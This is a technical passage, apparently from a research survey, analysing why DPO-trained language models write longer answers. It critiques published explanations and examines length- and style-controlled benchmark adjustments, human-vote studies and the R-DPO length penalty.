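Chosen responses in HH have roughly the lengths that a model would produce if it had a 1 in 80 chance of stopping after each token. At a beta of 0.1, the preference for length lowers that chance to about 1 in 184, which more than doubles the average length. In TL;DR, the preference $w$ is about 0.014 and lengths cluster around their mean. If they follow a normal distribution, the average rises by the variance times $w/\beta$.

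| | HH, average tokens | TL;DR, average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen responses | 80 | 38 |
| Predicted at beta 0.5 | 90 | 43 |
| Predicted at beta 0.1 | 184 | 65 |
| Predicted at beta 0.05 | No finite average | 93 |

In the HH column at 0.05, the reward for each extra token outweighs the chance of stopping, so the formula sets no limit on length. In practice, training runs are short, and the preference for length probably weakens at some point. The estimate also leaves out quality and assumes that training reaches the optimum. Even so, it is close to what Lu and colleagues observed when they trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO. The model's answers averaged 250 tokens on HH and 54 on TL;DR.

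The prediction uses only the lengths in the data and the value of beta. A linear model with no bias toward simple features would produce the same increase.

A low beta also lets the policy move further from the reference model, but that distance alone doesn't make answers longer. Park and colleagues found that low-beta models trained with a length penalty had a significantly higher KL divergence than unpenalised models at a beta of 0.5, but wrote answers of about the same length.

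### The sum over tokens

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the implicit reward is a sum:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Suppose again that beta is 0.1 and every token's log probability has risen by 0.02. For responses of 300 and 100 tokens, the margin is 0.4 if the longer one is chosen and −0.4 if the shorter one is.

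Lu and colleagues attribute verbosity to this dependence on length. Their argument holds only if log-ratios have a similar size and sign in both responses, and if long chosen responses have more effect on the update even though their larger margins reduce the pair's weight.

In the example, the pair's weight is 0.40 when the longer response is chosen and 0.60 when the shorter one is. If every token's gradient is equally large, the 300-token response receives an upward push of 120 units when chosen (0.40 × 300), compared with 60 units for the 100-token response (0.60 × 100). Lu and colleagues are therefore right that long chosen responses contribute more here, despite the lower weight.

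Suppose the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model is 0.02 for every token. DPO then pushes a long response down harder when it is rejected than it pushes it up when it is chosen. If long and short responses win equally often, the net push is against the long one. At −0.02 per token, the net push favours the long one. In both cases, the loss moves a uniform change in token probabilities back towards zero. Summing log-ratios over tokens therefore can't create a lasting preference for length when length doesn't predict the label. But if the data already favours longer responses, that preference can affect the margin through every extra token.

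To test their argument, Lu and colleagues took two subsets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. In one, the chosen response was always longer, and in the other it was always shorter. They trained Tulu2-13B-SFT on each subset and on the full data. They then repeated the training with a loss that uses the same number of tokens from both responses. The table gives average scores on five benchmarks. The starting model's average was 49.69.

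| Training pairs | Ordinary DPO | Equal token counts |
|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 51.97 | 52.81 |
| Chosen response always longer | 50.99 | 50.75 |
| Chosen response always shorter | 40.59 | 49.73 |

When the chosen response was always shorter, ordinary DPO lowered the model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 37.17 to 6.00. Lu and colleagues attribute this to underestimated rewards. However, length predicts the label perfectly in both subsets, so a model could have learned to prefer shorter responses from the data alone. The recovery in the last column is stronger evidence that the token sum matters, because the training pairs were the same. These results are benchmark scores and don't show how long the answers were.

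In another run, they averaged the log-ratios over tokens and rescaled the result. Tulu2's answers on AlpacaEval then averaged 283 tokens, compared with 372 after ordinary DPO. The training data were the same, so the form of the loss strongly affects how much longer the answers become.

### Why the likelihood argument fails

Liu and colleagues offer a different proof that DPO is sensitive to length. They treat the probabilities of the two responses as variables and differentiate the loss with respect to each. The ratio of the two derivatives is

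$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right| = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}$$

Longer responses usually have much lower probabilities, so Liu and colleagues infer that DPO mainly raises the probability of the chosen response when it is the longer one. When the rejected response is longer, DPO mainly lowers its probability, which they say does not necessarily make the shorter response more likely. They conclude that verbosity comes mainly from raising the probability of long chosen responses.

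The derivatives are correct, but training changes the model's parameters, not the two probabilities directly. By the chain rule, each derivative must be multiplied by $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. The probabilities then cancel:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

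Both responses have the same coefficient. The size of the supposed imbalance is another reason to doubt it. If each token has a probability of about one half, a 100-token response is about $10^{60}$ times as likely as a 300-token one. If that ratio governed training, one of the two responses would have almost no influence.

Liu and colleagues also measured the gap between the log probabilities of chosen and rejected responses during training, then recalculated it after cutting the longer response to the length of the shorter one. For Llama2-13B-Chat, this raised the average gap by 19.66 when the chosen response was longer and lowered it by 14.01 when the rejected one was longer. The figures for Llama3-8B-Instruct were 18.37 and 13.68. These changes measure how much length affects raw log probability. DPO's margin also subtracts the reference model's log probabilities, which depend on length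 in much the same way, so the figures don't measure the effect of length on the margin.

Their ablation on Llama3-8B-Instruct gives more direct evidence. It reduces the weight of the tail, the part of the longer response past the end of the shorter one.

| Loss | Average tokens on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 393 |
| Less weight on chosen tails | 352 |
| Less weight on rejected tails | 351 |
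| Less weight on both | 308 |

The tails of chosen and rejected responses mattered equally, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that raising the probability of long chosen responses is the main cause. The token-sum account also doesn't predict the result for rejected tails, because suppressing the tail of a long rejected response ought to restrain length, so weakening that suppression should have made answers longer. Liu and colleagues suggest that the change redirects training towards the shorter chosen response, but the ablation doesn't test this explanation.

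They also define a "length sensitivity coefficient" as the reduction in tail weight that gives the best results. It was 0.7 for Llama2-13B-Chat, 0.5 for Llama3-8B-Instruct and 0.4 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct, and they infer that more capable models are less sensitive to length. But Llama2-13B-Chat had the highest coefficient, and ordinary DPO lengthened its answers by only 8%, the least of the three. The best-performing reduction therefore need not match how much DPO lengthens a model's answers.

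### Longer answers than the data contain

In RLHF, the reward model keeps scoring new answers as the policy changes, so the policy can exploit its errors on unfamiliar text. DPO doesn't score new answers during training, but Park and colleagues found what looked like the same problem. For models trained with beta at 0.1, length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in implicit reward on the models' own answers, even though the relation was weak on the dataset's responses. They concluded that DPO's length problem comes from exploitation outside the training distribution.

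Fixed pairs can affect answers longer than any in the dataset because the model uses the same parameters for both. The stop token, which ends a response, is the simplest example. Suppose DPO halves the chance of stopping after each token from 1 in 80 to 1 in 160 and changes nothing else. Average length doubles. The log-ratio is now about +0.0063 for each token that continues the answer and −0.69 for the stop token. With beta at 0.1, a response of $n$ tokens has an implicit reward of approximately

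$$0.1 \times (0.0063\,n - 0.69)$$

This change, which doubles the length of the model's output, shifts the implicit reward by −0.03 for a response of 57 tokens, the median for chosen responses in HH, and by +0.18 for one of 400 tokens. If the chosen response is four tokens longer than the rejected one, the change adds 0.0025 to the margin, so it barely affects the loss on a typical pair.

Research on other tasks suggests that stopping behaviour may not carry over well to unfamiliar lengths. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) compared networks trained with and without a stop token, then made both continue to the correct length. The networks trained with a stop token did worse on sequences longer than the training examples, and their internal states tracked length in a way that didn't extrapolate. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025), on image captioning, describes earlier work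 where models trained on long captions kept writing after covering everything relevant. The paper attributes this partly to the stop token becoming less likely. Neither result comes from DPO, and Park and colleagues measured the reward of whole responses, which doesn't isolate the stop token.

The loss also allows probability to move to responses outside the dataset, because lowering the log probabilities of both responses by the same amount leaves the margin unchanged. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* notes that DPO and related methods often reduce the total probability of the responses in the data. The lost probability has to go to other responses, and the loss doesn't determine which ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation with DPO and two related methods, at three model sizes from 1 to 6.9 billion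 parameters, so the problem is not limited to DPO's loss.

### Does the reward really change outside the data?

A reward that depends on length in the same way everywhere could still correlate more strongly with length on the model's own answers than on the dataset, if length varies more in those answers. The size of the increase depends on how strong the correlation was on the dataset. If length explains 5% of the variance in reward on the dataset, and the standard deviation of length is three times as large on the model's answers, length will explain 32% there, provided that all other variation stays the same. If length explained 1% on the dataset, the same change would raise it to only 8%.

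*Reward Bias Substitution* defines a reward's reliance on a feature as the feature's coefficient in the best linear approximation to the reward over a particular set of responses. The coefficient can therefore differ between a test set and the model's own output, even when the reward function is the same.

There is also a correlation that appears whenever a model's own answers are scored this way. When the trained model samples a token, the expected log-ratio for that token is

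$$\mathbb{E}_{y_t \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right] = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) \ge 0$$

with the divergence taken between the two models' next-token distributions. Each sampled token adds to the implicit reward on average, because a model tends to pick tokens that it considers more likely than the reference does. Longer answers contain more of these tokens and so usually have higher implicit rewards. Responses written by other models or by people don't have this property.

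Length can have a large effect on the summed log-ratio. Suppose each token in the model's own answers has an average log-ratio of 0.02. When two distributions are close, the variance of the log-ratio is about twice its average, or 0.04 per token. If answer lengths have a mean of 250 tokens and a standard deviation of 100, differences in length contribute a variance of 4 to the sum, and differences between individual tokens contribute 10. Length then explains 4/14, or 29%, of the variance. This calculation treats tokens as independent and doesn't assume that the model has learned any preference for length.

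The models that Park and colleagues trained with a length penalty fit this explanation. With a strong penalty, the implicit reward was negatively correlated with length on the dataset, and penalised models generally wrote answers of ordinary length. Yet length still explained a large share of the reward's variance on their own answers. Models that had learned to favour shorter answers on the dataset can hardly have produced this result by exploiting a reward for extra length.

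The 30–46% figure is therefore weak evidence that the reward rises more steeply with length beyond the lengths in the data. A better test would have a different model write answers across the same range of lengths and check whether the implicit reward still rises. Another would repeat the measurement on a model trained only on pairs of equal length, to show how much of the correlation comes from sampling alone. The evidence that the model writes unusually long answers is much firmer, since Park and colleagues counted those answers directly.

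### What the weak correlation means for simplicity bias

If DPO favoured length because length is a simple feature, the implicit reward should track length on the training responses. The weak correlation there counts against any strong version of this explanation. We would expect the same weak correlation from an unbiased linear model. At the estimated weight of 0.00072 per token, a difference of one standard deviation in length changes the HH reward by only 0.05.

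However, this test could miss a small bias. Doubling the weight on length has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving beta from 0.1, which was enough to remove any limit on length in the earlier calculation. A model could therefore rely on length twice as much as the data justify and write very long answers, yet still show a weak correlation on the dataset. The test could also miss a bias if DPO makes the tokens in the dataset's responses less likely, because longer responses would lose more log-probability in total, which could cancel a learned reward for length.

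Output length is the more sensitive measure. In the same calculation, doubling the average length in HH requires a weight of about 0.00063 per token, slightly below the 0.00072 that the data justify. The doubling can therefore be explained without simplicity bias, although Park and colleagues found that length kept rising after that point. The calculation is too rough to detect a weight modestly above what the data justify.

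### Changes in early tokens

DPO changes the beginning of an answer more than the rest. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* compared three models, from the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral-NeMo families, with their DPO versions and found that the KL divergence between each model and its DPO version was largest at early positions. *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in a DPO model based on Llama 3. One reason may be that later tokens are easier to predict, which leaves less room for change. In a sample of 1,000 responses, *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* found that the probability of later tokens reached about 0.9.

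This fits poorly with the equal log-ratios in the token-sum example. If the log-ratio instead starts at 0.02 and halves every 50 tokens, the margin between the 300-token and 100-token responses falls from 0.4 to about 0.03, because most of the extra tokens contribute almost nothing. KL divergence has no sign and is measured on the model's own answers, so it doesn't show the log-ratios on the training pairs. Still, the token sum probably affects the margin less than the simple example suggests.

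The concentration of KL divergence at early positions doesn't rule out a change in how often the model stops. Lowering the chance of a stop token from 1 in 80 to 1 in 160 adds only 0.002 to the KL divergence at each position. That would be almost invisible on Qi and colleagues' plot, where the vertical axis extends to 0.35.

They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs with both responses cut short. Its length-controlled win rate, which estimates the win rate if responses were equally long, was 21.45% before DPO. After DPO, it was 24.90% with full responses, 25.19% with the first half of each and 24.85% with the first 40%, but only 21.13% with the first quarter. The early part of a response therefore seems to contain most of what DPO needs to raise this score. The shortened pairs could still contain a length cue, since a response twice as long as the other is still twice as long after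 both are cut in half.

DPO may not have made answers longer in this experiment. Before DPO, the model's raw win rate was higher than its length-controlled win rate. After DPO on full responses, the raw rate was 23.92%, below the length-controlled rate, which suggests that answers had become shorter relative to the baseline's.

Early tokens could also make an answer long by committing the model to a plan. An answer that begins by offering ten suggestions will be longer than one that begins with a single recommendation, even if the model then continues exactly as the reference would. In another experiment, Qi and colleagues sampled the first part of each answer from the DPO model and the rest from the reference, to study the trade-off between reward and KL divergence. Measuring the length of these mixed answers would separate the two explanations. The opening would be responsible if answers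 stayed long after an early switch to the reference, whereas a return to the reference's usual length would mean that the cause lies in later tokens, including the end-of-sequence token.

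## How much of the measured improvement surface cues explain

A claim that length or formatting "explains" what DPO does can rest on any of three measurements. The first is how well the cue predicts the labels in the training data. The second is the share of variance in implicit reward that the cue explains, which Park and colleagues put at 30% to 46%. The third is how much of a model's gain in win rate would disappear if its answers had not become longer or more formatted. The first two don't determine the third, which also depends on the judge. If the judge ignored length, longer answers would add nothing to the win rate, even if length explained most of the variance in implicit reward.

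### The length-controlled win rate

AlpacaEval consists of 805 instructions. The model under test answers each one, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares the answer with GPT-4 Turbo's own. The judge gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the raw win rate.

Asking a model for longer answers is enough to raise its win rate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 Turbo with its own ordinary answers. Its win rate rose from 50.0% to 64.3% when they told it to give as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9% when they told it to be concise.

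They therefore estimate what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. For each model $m$ and instruction $x$, they fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\left(\theta_m + \phi_m \tanh\!\Big(\frac{\Delta\ell}{s}\Big) + \psi_m\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's general strength relative to the baseline, and $\Delta\ell$ is the length of its answer minus the length of the baseline's. Dividing by the standard deviation $s$ puts the difference on a common scale, and the tanh makes very large differences count for little more than large ones. The last term accounts for how hard each instruction is for the baseline. Dubois and colleagues estimate $\gamma_x$ once from all models on the leaderboard and the other coefficients separately for each model. They then set the length term to zero and average the predictions over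 the instructions.

Suppose a model's answers are shorter than the baseline's before DPO, making the tanh term −0.5, and the same length as the baseline's afterwards, making it 0. Let $\phi_m$ be 1, let DPO raise $\theta_m$ from −1.0 to −0.6, and ignore differences between instructions. The raw win rate rises from 18.2% to 35.4%, a gain of 17.2 points. With the length term set to zero in both cases, it rises from 26.9% to 35.4%, a gain of 8.5 points, so about half of the improvement remains. The adjustment sets each version's length equal to the baseline's and never compares the two versions with each other.

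The estimate requires that, once the model and the instruction are accounted for, nothing else that affects the judge's choice varies with length. If a model writes longer answers on subjects it knows well, $\phi_m$ absorbs some of the benefit of that knowledge, and setting the term to zero removes that part of the benefit.

Deliberate manipulation can badly mislead the length regression. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where the answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but because the losing answers were always short, the regression predicted 25.9% at equal length. A penalty on $\phi_m$ reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. They found that the penalty made almost no difference to unmanipulated models.

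For ordinary models, the adjustment removes much, but not all, of the sensitivity to length. GPT-4 Turbo's length-controlled win rate was 41.9% with the concise prompt and 51.6% with the detailed one. Across 38 models, the adjustment raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07 for the difference).

Open models trained with human or AI feedback lost the most on the leaderboard. A Mistral model trained with DPO, whose answers averaged 2,616 characters, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. An older version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. Dubois and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with developers having exploited the judge's bias towards longer answers.

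### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang extended it with the difference between the two answers in length and in Markdown features such as headings, bold type and lists. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, use a version of the same model:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\,\Delta f\Big)$$

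Each $\beta$ is a model's strength, $\Delta f$ is the standardised difference in feature $f$, and $\gamma_f$ is that feature's association with winning. The style-controlled ranking orders the models by $\beta$, and so by how they would compare if their answers had the same features. For example, a model might win 55% of its votes while using two standard deviations more bold type than its opponents. If $\gamma$ for bold type is 0.1, the adjustment rates it equal to them.

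Because every model has its own $\beta$, a habit that never varies can't influence $\gamma_f$. The estimate comes from answers that are longer or more formatted than usual for the models that wrote them, but the ranking uses it to adjust for each model's permanent habits. This adjustment is wrong if a departure from a model's usual style means something different from a permanent habit. For example, one model may write more than usual because a question needs a fuller answer, while another writes at length whatever the question. AlpacaEval fits a separate length coefficient for each model, but style control in the arena uses one coefficient for all models and prompts.

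### Plain DPO with and without the adjustments

*AlphaDPO* (2024), which proposes a variant of DPO, gives raw and length-controlled AlpacaEval scores for models before and after ordinary DPO. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) instead test the Tülu 2 models on AdapAlpaca, their version of the benchmark. They had GPT-4 write reference answers in five length bands, from 0–200 words to 800–1,000, and compared each model's answers with references from the same band.

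The table shows win rates before and after DPO. The last two columns give the share of the raw gain that remains after the adjustment, calculated first in percentage points and then in log odds, the scale both regressions use.

| Model | Source | Raw win rate | Adjusted win rate | Share left, points | Share left, log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, first dataset | *AlphaDPO* | 23.6 → 38.1 | 24.0 → 40.2 | 112% | 110% |
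| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, second dataset | *AlphaDPO* | 23.6 → 50.8 | 24.0 → 51.9 | 103% | 102% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | *AlphaDPO* | 36.5 → 66.9 | 48.7 → 70.4 | 71% | 73% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | *AlphaDPO* | 15.4 → 17.9 | 19.0 → 20.3 | 52% | 46% |
| Tülu 2 7B | Hu and colleagues | 3.6 → 8.3 | 5.8 → 9.0 | 68% | 53% |
| Tülu 2 13B | Hu and colleagues | 4.4 → 10.8 | 8.1 → 13.2 | 79% | 56% |
| Tülu 2 70B | Hu and colleagues | 7.3 → 15.7 | 10.9 → 17.9 | 84% | 67% |

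In every row, more than half of the gain in percentage points remains after adjustment. If the adjustments are valid, longer answers do not explain most of DPO's improvement on this benchmark for these models.

The share varies partly because DPO changes answer length more in some models than in others. Before DPO, Gemma's length-controlled win rate was 12.2 points above its raw win rate, which suggests that its answers were much shorter than the baseline's. Afterwards the gap was 3.5 points. DPO seems to have brought Gemma's answers close to the baseline's length, which raised its raw win rate. Llama's two rates were nearly equal before DPO and differed by about two points or less afterwards, so length contributed little to its gain.

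Llama's share also exceeds 100% in other runs. *AlphaPO* (2025) reports win rates of 36.8% raw and 39.2% length-controlled for a DPO-trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) reports 39.5% and 41.8% for another. With the starting scores from the table, the shares are 115% and 112%. The answers in these runs averaged about 1,900 characters, slightly shorter than the baseline's 2,049. The excess over 100% is small compared with sampling error, since *AlphaPO* reports an uncertainty of 1.4 points for its Llama win rate.

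*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* lists Gemma's raw rate after DPO as 70.4% and its length-controlled rate as 66.9%, while *AlphaDPO* reverses the two labels. If the first labelling were right, the share of the improvement left would be 54%, not 71%. The *AlphaDPO* labels are more likely to be correct, because the length-controlled rate is also higher than the raw rate in the separate Gemma run in *AlphaPO*, at 67.8% against 65.8%.

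The Mistral row is too noisy to support any conclusion, because when the raw gain is only a few points, ordinary differences between runs can change the share drastically. *SimPO* (2024) scores the same starting model at 14.7% raw and 17.1% length-controlled. With these starting scores in place of the table's, the share is 100%. With the table's starting scores and the DPO result from *AlphaPO* (22.2% raw and 22.0% length-controlled), it is 44%.

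The choice between percentage points and log odds matters most for Tülu 2, whose win rates are low. A given improvement in log odds adds more percentage points to a 10% win rate than to a 5% one. Matching lengths raises the starting win rate, so the remaining gain looks larger in percentage points. In log odds, matching lengths removes between a third and nearly half of Tülu 2's gain.

AdapAlpaca also changes the reference answer when a model's answers get longer. DPO raised the average length of the Tülu 2 answers from 184–204 words to 267–283, so many of them moved from the first length band to the second and were compared with a longer, probably better, GPT-4 answer. The bands are also so wide that two answers in the same band can differ by almost 200 words.

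### Formatting can matter when length does not

None of those adjustments account for bold type or lists. *AlphaDPO* also reports results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder prompts, with a style-controlled win rate that adjusts for Markdown as well as length. The table gives the gain from DPO in percentage points.

| Model | Raw | Length-controlled | Style-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, first dataset | 8.8 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
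| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, second dataset | 11.5 | 9.3 | 4.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 16.7 | 13.4 | 11.9 |

Mistral gained about half a point on all three measures. In the second Llama run, 81% of the gain remained after length control but only 35% after style control. On AlpacaEval, length control removed none of that model's gain, so a researcher who checked only for length would have concluded that surface cues played no part.

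The two Llama runs started from the same model. The second dataset gave a higher raw win rate than the first (33.9% against 31.2%) but a lower style-controlled one (26.1% against 31.9%). A developer choosing between them by raw win rate would have picked the dataset that did less to improve anything other than style. However, this is only one pair of runs, and their training settings may have differed as well as their data.

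### Bold type in French votes

Human votes show a similar overlap between cues. Zilinskas and colleagues analysed 137,293 decisive votes from compar:IA, a chatbot arena run by the French government, released in July 2026. They measured only the text visible when each user voted, and their models include the identity of both chatbots.

In a sample of 127,092 votes, one standard deviation more bold type was associated with 20.4% higher odds of winning when the regression included only formatting. When the regression also included length and language features such as readability and variety of vocabulary, the figure fell to 11.0% (95% interval 8.8% to 13.6%). In an otherwise even contest, these odds correspond to winning 54.6% and 52.6% of votes. The added features reduced the association by about 44% in log odds.

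That percentage does not measure how much of bold type's effect was actually due to length, because longer answers tend to contain more bold type and more lists, and a regression can separate these effects only through votes where the features differ. The estimates also depend on which features are included. When Zilinskas and colleagues fitted each formatting feature separately, lists had an association of 16.8%. This fell to 6.6% when they included other formatting and to 1.7% in the full model, where it was no longer statistically significant.

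The associations also vary with context. In the full model, bold type went with 15.8% higher odds of winning when users voted after one turn and 3.1% after several. Users choose whether to continue a conversation, so this doesn't show that longer conversations make people discount formatting. Extra length was also much more strongly associated with winning among short answers (44.6% per standard deviation) than among long ones (6.3%), a difference that a single coefficient for length hides.

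The data can't show whether formatting sways voters or just accompanies better answers. Models with higher ratings used more formatting (a correlation of 0.60), which fits both explanations. On the live leaderboard in July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. These moves don't validate the adjustment, even if they look plausible to anyone who already believes GPT-5.3 is the better model.

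Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with benchmarks that don't use votes. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, the rank correlation was 0.717 with the raw ranking, 0.703 after controlling for formatting and 0.635 after controlling for everything they measured. Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks they could use, though every interval for the change included zero. The adjustment may do no harm, but there is no sign that it brings the ranking closer to capability.

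### Making the weaker answer longer

Unlike a regression on votes, an experiment can change the lengths of the answers and ask the same people again. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with legal work in *JudgmentBench*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 tasks with prompts for excellent, good or intermediate quality, and practising lawyers chose between them. The answer from the higher-quality prompt was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, and the lawyers preferred it in 66.9%.

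In a follow-up, twelve of the lawyers returned to 300 pairs they had already judged. Yang and colleagues kept the excellent answer in each pair and generated a new version of the weaker one, with a target length that reversed the original length gap. If the excellent answer had 1,200 words and the weaker one 800, the target was about 1,600. The excellent answers' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, a drop of 26.7 points (95% interval 11.3 to 41.1).

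Yang and colleagues divide the original advantage into a length component $L$ and a remainder $Q$:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Solving gives 13.3 points for $L$ and 7.0 for $Q$. About 66% of the advantage over chance was associated with length, and the excellent answers would have won 57.0% of comparisons at equal length. The estimate of the remaining share is imprecise, with an interval from 5.8% to 56.5% that ignores any dependence between judgments on the same task.

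The experiment provides good evidence that the lawyers' preference for the excellent answers depended on those answers being longer. It can't distinguish a preference for length from a preference for the content Claude added to make the answers longer. Yang and colleagues note that the longer versions may include more useful analysis, and that both rewriting an answer and selecting it for its word count may change its quality in other ways.

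The division into $L$ and $Q$ depends on whether the new material made the weaker answers better. If that improvement caused 10 points of the excellent answers' drop, only 16.7 points would come from length, $L$ would be 8.4, and length would account for 41% of the original advantage, not 66%.

The original comparisons also show no steady relation between the size of the length gap and the lawyers' choices. The better answer won 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest difference in word count and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest. The lawyers may have responded to which answer was longer but not much to how much longer it was. If so, a formula in which preference grows smoothly with the difference in length would describe their choices poorly.

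### What if the extra length is worth having?

All of these adjustments treat a preference for longer answers as something to remove. But a model that learns to explain its reasoning, mention an important exception or answer the second half of a question will write longer answers as a result, so some of the added length is part of the improvement. A length-controlled comparison estimates how good the answer would be if the model had left something else out to make room for the exception, a choice no user faces. On this view, the length-controlled gain understates what DPO achieved, most of all for models that had been too terse.

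Hu and colleagues make this argument more precise. They divide an answer's quality into desirability, which covers length-independent properties such as correctness and consistency, and information mass, the amount of information in the answer. They measure information mass by conditional entropy and assume that quality increases with the sum of desirability and information mass.

They tested this by prompting GPT-4 in different ways and comparing the results with its ordinary answers. Repeating an answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Answers full of unrelated detail also lost badly, although their entropy was similar to that of ordinary answers. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. The judge, also GPT-4, evidently didn't reward length as such.

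Human raters had similar preferences. The table compares their choices on AlpacaEval with the judge's raw and length-controlled win rates for three ways of prompting GPT-4. The "enhanced" prompt asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers.

| Prompt | Human raters | Raw win rate | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Enhanced | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

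The raw rate was within about 5 points of the human figure each time, while the length-controlled rate was off by between 7 and 24. Hu and colleagues see this as a fault in the length-controlled rate. It is a fault if the aim is to predict which answer people will choose, but Dubois and colleagues were estimating the preference at equal length. People rarely preferred the concise answers, yet length control more than doubled those answers' score, so the adjustment can overrate answers that leave too much out.

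These raters appear to disagree with the people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, who mostly preferred the shorter version. This is probably because the longer answers in that study were padded rewrites, while Hu and colleagues asked for comprehensive coverage of the question.

The argument for treating length as quality also has gaps. Entropy rises with any new material, whether or not the reader needs it. Hu and colleagues also define desirability as independent of length, so their experiments can't show that the two parts of quality are fully separable in real answers. If information is part of quality, matching answers by length, as AdapAlpaca does, removes some of the quality that the benchmark should measure.

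Their results still make it hard to treat everything that length control removes as false improvement, but the gains that remain may not all be real. GPT-4 Turbo kept some of the benefit of the detailed prompt after length control, and the second Llama run on Arena-Hard lost most of its gain only when the adjustment included formatting.

It is still unclear what the additional words in answers from DPO-trained models contain. The 7B Tülu 2 model's answers became 39% longer after DPO. Readers could count the correct and relevant points in answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. If the count also rose by about 39%, length control would be removing a real improvement. If it barely changed, the part of the win-rate gain that disappears under length control would mostly be a reward for padding.

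## DPO variants that control length

Several DPO variants change the loss to keep answers short, without changing the training pairs. Some penalize each token. Others try to cancel the advantage a long response gets from summing more per-token log-ratios.

### R-DPO: a charge for every token

Park and colleagues subtract a charge of $\alpha$ per token from the objective behind DPO, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response:

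$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y) - \alpha|y|] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The best policy now tilts the reference probabilities towards $r - \alpha|y|$ instead of $r$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \alpha|y| + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here $r$ is still the reward behind the annotators' choices, including any taste they have for length. In the Bradley-Terry model $Z(x)$ cancels as before, and the R-DPO loss on a pair is

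$$-\log \sigma\big(\text{margin} + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

The plus sign is correct even though it lowers the loss when the chosen response is longer, because the added term is a constant that training can't change. When the chosen response is longer, the term already accounts for part of the preference, so the policy learns less from that pair, whereas the policy has to offset the term when the chosen response is shorter.

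The direction of each pair's gradient stays the same, and only its weight changes, to $\sigma(-\text{margin} - \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|))$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the initial weight falls from 0.50 to 0.27 if the chosen response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, and rises to 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter.

Models trained with a length penalty and a low beta wrote answers about as long as those of unpenalised models with a beta of 0.5. The penalised models had higher win rates when GPT-4 was the judge, by close to 20% on HH and close to 15% on TL;DR.

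This comparison changes beta as well as the penalty, and a model trained with a beta of 0.5 has less freedom to improve. At the same beta, the penalty raised the win rate slightly on HH and lowered it slightly on TL;DR, but neither change was statistically significant. The safer conclusion is that R-DPO removed much of the extra length without measurably lowering the win rate, which is still a good result because the judge tends to favour long answers.

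### How large the charge should be

In the log-linear model, if annotators reward each token by $w$ and the per-token length penalty is $\alpha$, the policy ends up with a length weight of $w - \alpha$. The penalty therefore cancels the preference for length when $\alpha = w$ and reverses it when $\alpha > w$.

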